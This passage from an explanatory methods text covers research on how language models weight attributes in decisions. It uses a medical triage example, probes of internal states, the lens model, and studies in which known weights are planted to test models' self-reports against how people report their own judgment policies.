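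The researcher can learn more by asking the model two extra questions, each in a new conversation: which patient is at higher risk, and which patient the physician would choose. They then fit a policy to the model's predictions about the physician, as they do to the model's own choices.

| Why the model gives risk no weight | Which patient is at higher risk? | Which patient would the physician choose? | What might help |
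|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't detect the risk | Wrong about half the time | Predictions ignore risk | Describing the risk more plainly |
| It doesn't know the expert's weight | Correct | Predictions ignore risk | Stating the weight or giving example decisions |
| It knows the weight but doesn't apply it | Correct | Predictions use risk as the physician does | An instruction to decide as the physician would, or further training |

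The model needs information about the physician to make these predictions, such as a written statement or a few past decisions. The same information has to be in the prompt when the model makes its own choices. Otherwise, the difference in prompts could explain the difference in weights.

Unless the prompt asks a model in the last row to decide as the physician would, the model need not use the physician's weights, and the gap may reflect a difference in values rather than an error.

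### Recognizing evidence without using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, compared what 13 models could identify with what affected their choices. They built 500 scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact, such as an object's location. In the main comparison, one source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. They asked the models which source had the better record and, in a separate request, to choose between the two accounts. They then swapped only the records and measured how many percentage points the choices moved toward the source that now had the better one.

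The table gives results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows how much the choices changed when the reports came from separate pieces of evidence instead of one shared piece.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
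| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 55 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but the effect of reliability on their choices ranged from none to a complete reversal. Zhang and colleagues didn't define a correct choice, but a judge with no other information would presumably always follow the source with the better record, as GPT-6 Sol did.

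An effect of zero doesn't prove that the weight is zero. When researchers only count choices, a strong order effect can hide a small weight, as we saw with the triage pairs. Order alone moved the choices of an older model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 44 points.

How well a model identifies an attribute also depends on the question it is asked. Qwen3.5-27B picked the better of two unequal records 99% of the time, but it gave both exact counts in only 55% of trials and never identified two equal records as equal. In triage, the researcher should ask for each patient's risk as well as which risk is higher, because a model can't weigh an eight-point gap properly if it can identify only the gap's direction.

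Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the records more. They restated the relevant facts in prose, arranged the same facts in a ledger, or added a general rule for weighing evidence to the ledger. The table shows the effect of swapping the records, in percentage points, over all 500 scenarios.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
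| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, although they could already answer questions about the records. Irrelevant text of the same length didn't help, so the improvement came from the facts themselves. Detecting an attribute when asked is apparently easier than using it in a choice without a reminder.

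The rule had a larger effect, as we'd expect if the larger models had lacked a way to weigh the records. But they may have already known such a rule and applied it only when told to. The same could be true of the models that moved closer to the European Court's weights after reading its policy. Asking the larger models how much the records should count, before giving them the rule, would help settle this.

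The smallest model comes closest to knowing a weight without applying it, since it was given both the facts and the rule. The rule still had some influence, raising the effect of separate evidence from 36 to 58 points.

These experiments used artificial scenarios about disputed facts, and the attempts to change the weights involved only one family of models. Effect sizes also depended on the scenario. Separate evidence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 1 point in the main design but by 42 points in another set of scenarios. A weight recovered from one set of cases may therefore not apply to other kinds of cases.

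### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine a language model's internal states directly, which they can't do with a physician. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses this to split the judge's side of the lens model into two lenses, one for how the language model represents a text internally and one for how it turns that representation into an answer.

Laubrock studied six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

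Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal states, to see what the models represented. The median probe had an AUC of about 0.83 for chats, 0.97 for newspaper segments and over 0.99 for summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and some ranked the texts backwards. Gemma 3 12B's answers on the chats had an AUC of about 0.40 before post-training and 0.28 after. Across the six models and three sets of texts, post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average decline was equivalent to about 0.1 in AUC for a model near chance.

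These figures describe the models' graded preferences. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same yes-or-no answer to more than 95% of the texts, so simple accuracy would have revealed little about what it was responding to.

Laubrock also applied the lens model equation to the chats, with 34 text properties as attributes and true authorship as the standard. After post-training, G was between −0.49 and −0.61 for four of the models, which means they used the properties in roughly the wrong direction. They treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, but in this set the people's messages had more long words and adjectives. One of the four, Qwen3, already had a G of −0.53 before post-training. OLMo 2's G rose to 0.37 after post-training.

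The probes' G was between 0.69 and 0.78, but this doesn't show that the models knew how to weigh the properties. Laubrock notes that a high G is expected because the probes learned from the correct answers. A classifier that used only word frequencies, without a language model, separated the chats at least as well.

The same problem would arise in triage. If a model represents risk, pain and waiting time in a form that a probe can read, a probe trained on the physician's choices will find the physician's weights even if the model knows nothing about the physician, because the weights come from the probe's training data. Probes can test whether a model detects an attribute, but a probe trained this way can't show that the model knows the expert's weight.

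Swapping internal states between two versions of a model gives better evidence about where a judgment changes. Laubrock did this with Apertus 1.5, whose developers had released its intermediate versions. On the textbook summaries, the original version had an AUC of about 0.62, and the version after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, was at chance. Laubrock then replaced some of the fine-tuned version's internal states, halfway through the network, with the original's. Replacing the states for the text itself left the answers at chance, but replacing the states for the question that followed the text raised the AUC to about 0.61.

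Post-training can also improve how a model uses what it represents. Before post-training, Apertus tended to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" backwards (AUC of about 0.27), although a probe could separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's answers also separated them almost perfectly.

Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changes how a model reads out information it already represents. The evidence is strongest from the middle of the network onward. In earlier layers, post-training sometimes changed the representation of the text as well. At one such layer in OLMo 2, for example, the fine-tuned version's states for the negated statement could alone account for 82% of the improvement.

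Some of the poor performance on authorship came from a lack of information about which properties indicated AI writing. Adding 16 labeled examples to the prompt reliably improved the chat judgments in 8 of 11 cases. But the examples didn't close the gap between the original and post-trained models, so missing information about the right weights probably wasn't the whole explanation.

Laubrock then fine-tuned the original OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or together with about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news articles. Adding the judgments raised the AUC for newspaper segments from about 0.48 to 0.94 but lowered it for chats from about 0.51 to 0.34. The probes for the texts themselves hardly changed. The model had learned to rely on features that indicate AI writing in news but human writing in chats. Fine-tuning a model on one physician's choices could similarly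 raise G on the training cases and lower it on others.

The models in this study were small, and the internal exchanges for authorship involved only two of them. Authorship also has a correct answer, but when a model represents a patient's pain and gives it little weight, the internal evidence can't show whether the model is misusing the information or has different priorities.

### What people can report about their own weights

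Chen and colleagues cite a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, along with later work, for the finding that the weights people report only partly match the weights recovered from their judgments. This suggests caution about asking judges for their weights, though asking would be much easier than inferring the weights from hundreds of choices.

People seem to show more insight into their own judgment policies when the test is easier. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people were better at recognizing their own policy among other people's than at stating it. Recognition doesn't require turning a vague sense of importance into numbers.

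*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* used a similar test with 32 British GPs, who tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included other GPs' policies. They identified the policies they had stated no better than the ones researchers had derived statistically.

Stated and recovered weights can differ even when a judge has good insight. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that the comparison involves two attempts to recover a policy, one statistical and one by asking, and that either can fail. For example, if a judge with perfect insight and a linear fit of 0.60 judges 30 cases with eight attributes, the earlier formula for estimation error gives an expected G of only 0.82 between the stated and fitted policies.

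The form of the policy can also affect how much insight people appear to have. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) found that regression equations reproduced people's judgments more accurately than their stated weights did. But when people described a policy that was essentially a weighted sum, its predictions correlated highly with the regression's. A physician whose description includes exceptions may appear less insightful simply because the fitted equation can't represent them.

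Chen and colleagues' study of AI responses suggests that people's concrete statements reveal more about the weights they use than their abstract ones do. People's ratings of how much they valued qualities such as factuality were unrelated, on average, to the text features meant to measure those qualities. But people who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight when rating responses, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when Chen and colleagues counted only requests from earlier conversations. People's relative priorities among the abstract qualities added no detectable information about the weight they gave to length.

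The reasons people gave for particular choices also matched their impressions of the responses better than they matched the text itself. People who said they chose a response because it was factual usually rated it as factual too, but their reason was a poor guide to the response's measurable features. A physician who says a patient "seemed more urgent" may be just as sincere without making clear whether urgency meant risk, pain or something else.

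The study is weaker evidence about individual insight, because most people had only about six conversations. Weights estimated from two halves of one person's conversations had an average correlation of 0.02. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that they should expect correlations this low even if people's weights differed in stable ways. With so little data on each person, a mismatch between reported and estimated weights could easily come from error in the regression estimates.

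### Testing self-reports with planted weights

In studies like these, nobody knows the true attribute weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues dealt with this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) by planting known weights in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Atkinson and colleagues later used the same approach in the Qwen3 study described earlier.

This study also used 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, each with random weights on five attributes, here between −100 and 100. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character without ever showing the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and a logistic regression on those choices estimated the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

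| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and recovered weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Recovered weights and the model's report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Recovered weights and the report of a model without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Recovered weights and the report after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Planted weights test the regression because its estimates can be compared with a known answer. As in the Qwen3 study, the correlation between planted and estimated weights can fall below 1 because the model learned the weights imperfectly or because the regression recovered them imperfectly. If these errors are independent, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.84 is the product of the learning and recovery accuracies, so neither can be below 0.84.

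Random weights also make it much harder for a model to guess the right report. A model might correctly guess that it prefers large condos from the fact that most people do, but Macbeth was as likely to prefer small ones. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because they made choices and reported weights in separate conversations. The near-zero correlations for models without the fine-tuning confirm that general knowledge helped little.

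The regression's errors also make the reports look less accurate than they are. Under the same assumption, the correlation between GPT-4o's reports and the weights it actually used was at most 0.54 / 0.84 = 0.64.

But a model could reach a correlation this high without knowing the size of each weight. The planted weights could be positive or negative, so a report that gave every attribute the correct direction and the same size would have a correlation of 0.87 with them. Such a report would still reach 0.54 if it got the direction right for only 81% of the attributes. In triage, anyone can guess that more pain should count in a patient's favor, and the useful question is how much. Measuring the correlation only among attributes with the same direction would better test whether a model knows this.

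Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report their weights by showing them the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. The improvement extended to new characters with no planted weights, for whom the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging for getting models to report their ordinary priorities, but common sense can raise these correlations, since a model could use the same guess about which cereal Jean Valjean would like both to choose for him and to report his weights.

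Plunkett and colleagues cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation found between people's reported and recovered weights, so the trained models came fairly close. The models may have produced their reports by introspection, or fine-tuning on a character's choices may have taught them to describe that character accurately. Plunkett and colleagues did not test which explanation was right. Both models are old, and weights learned in a brief round of fine-tuning may be easier for a model to report than values from the rest of its training.

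A useful check in a triage study is to fine-tune a copy of the model on choices that follow known weights for risk, pain and waiting time, then measure how accurately the regression and the copy's own reports recover those weights. If the copy's reports are inaccurate, there is little reason to trust the original model's account of its priorities. If they are accurate, the researcher still has to compare the original model's reports with its choices, because its ordinary priorities could be harder to report than the planted weights.

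### Written priorities as the expert standard

A hospital might prefer to write down its priorities instead of asking physicians to judge 130 pairs. Written priorities take little effort to produce, anyone can read and dispute them, and the hospital can put them in a model's prompt. But they may differ from how its physicians decide, and comparing the model with the written version alone would not reveal the difference.

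Suppose the physician writes that risk, pain and waiting time matter equally, but the policy fitted to their choices has the expert's coefficients of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. Equal weights, as we saw, score 0.93 against this policy, so a model that followed the written priorities perfectly would also score 0.93. The shortfall would come from the physician's statement, and further training on the same statement wouldn't remove it.

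The wording of the statement can also cause a mismatch. "Risk matters most" is ambiguous unless the physician knows what range of risks to imagine, because the difference between 2% and 10% may outweigh a lot of pain while the difference between 5% and 6% may not. Researchers do better to ask about specific trade-offs, such as how much longer a patient would need to have waited to go ahead of someone whose risk is four percentage points higher. The answer is an exchange rate they can compare directly with the fitted weights.

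When the written and fitted policies still differ, the fitted one usually predicts the physician's next choice better, but the written one may be the one the physician would endorse on reflection. Either could therefore be the better standard. For example, a physician who believes waiting time should count more than it does in their choices may want a model to follow that belief.

The critical pairs, which make up 10 of the 162 trade-offs in this example, can settle this. The physician decides which patient in each pair should go first, without knowing which policy favors which patient. If the physician mostly agrees with the written policy, that policy is the better standard for what the model should do, and the fitted policy still describes what the physician does now.
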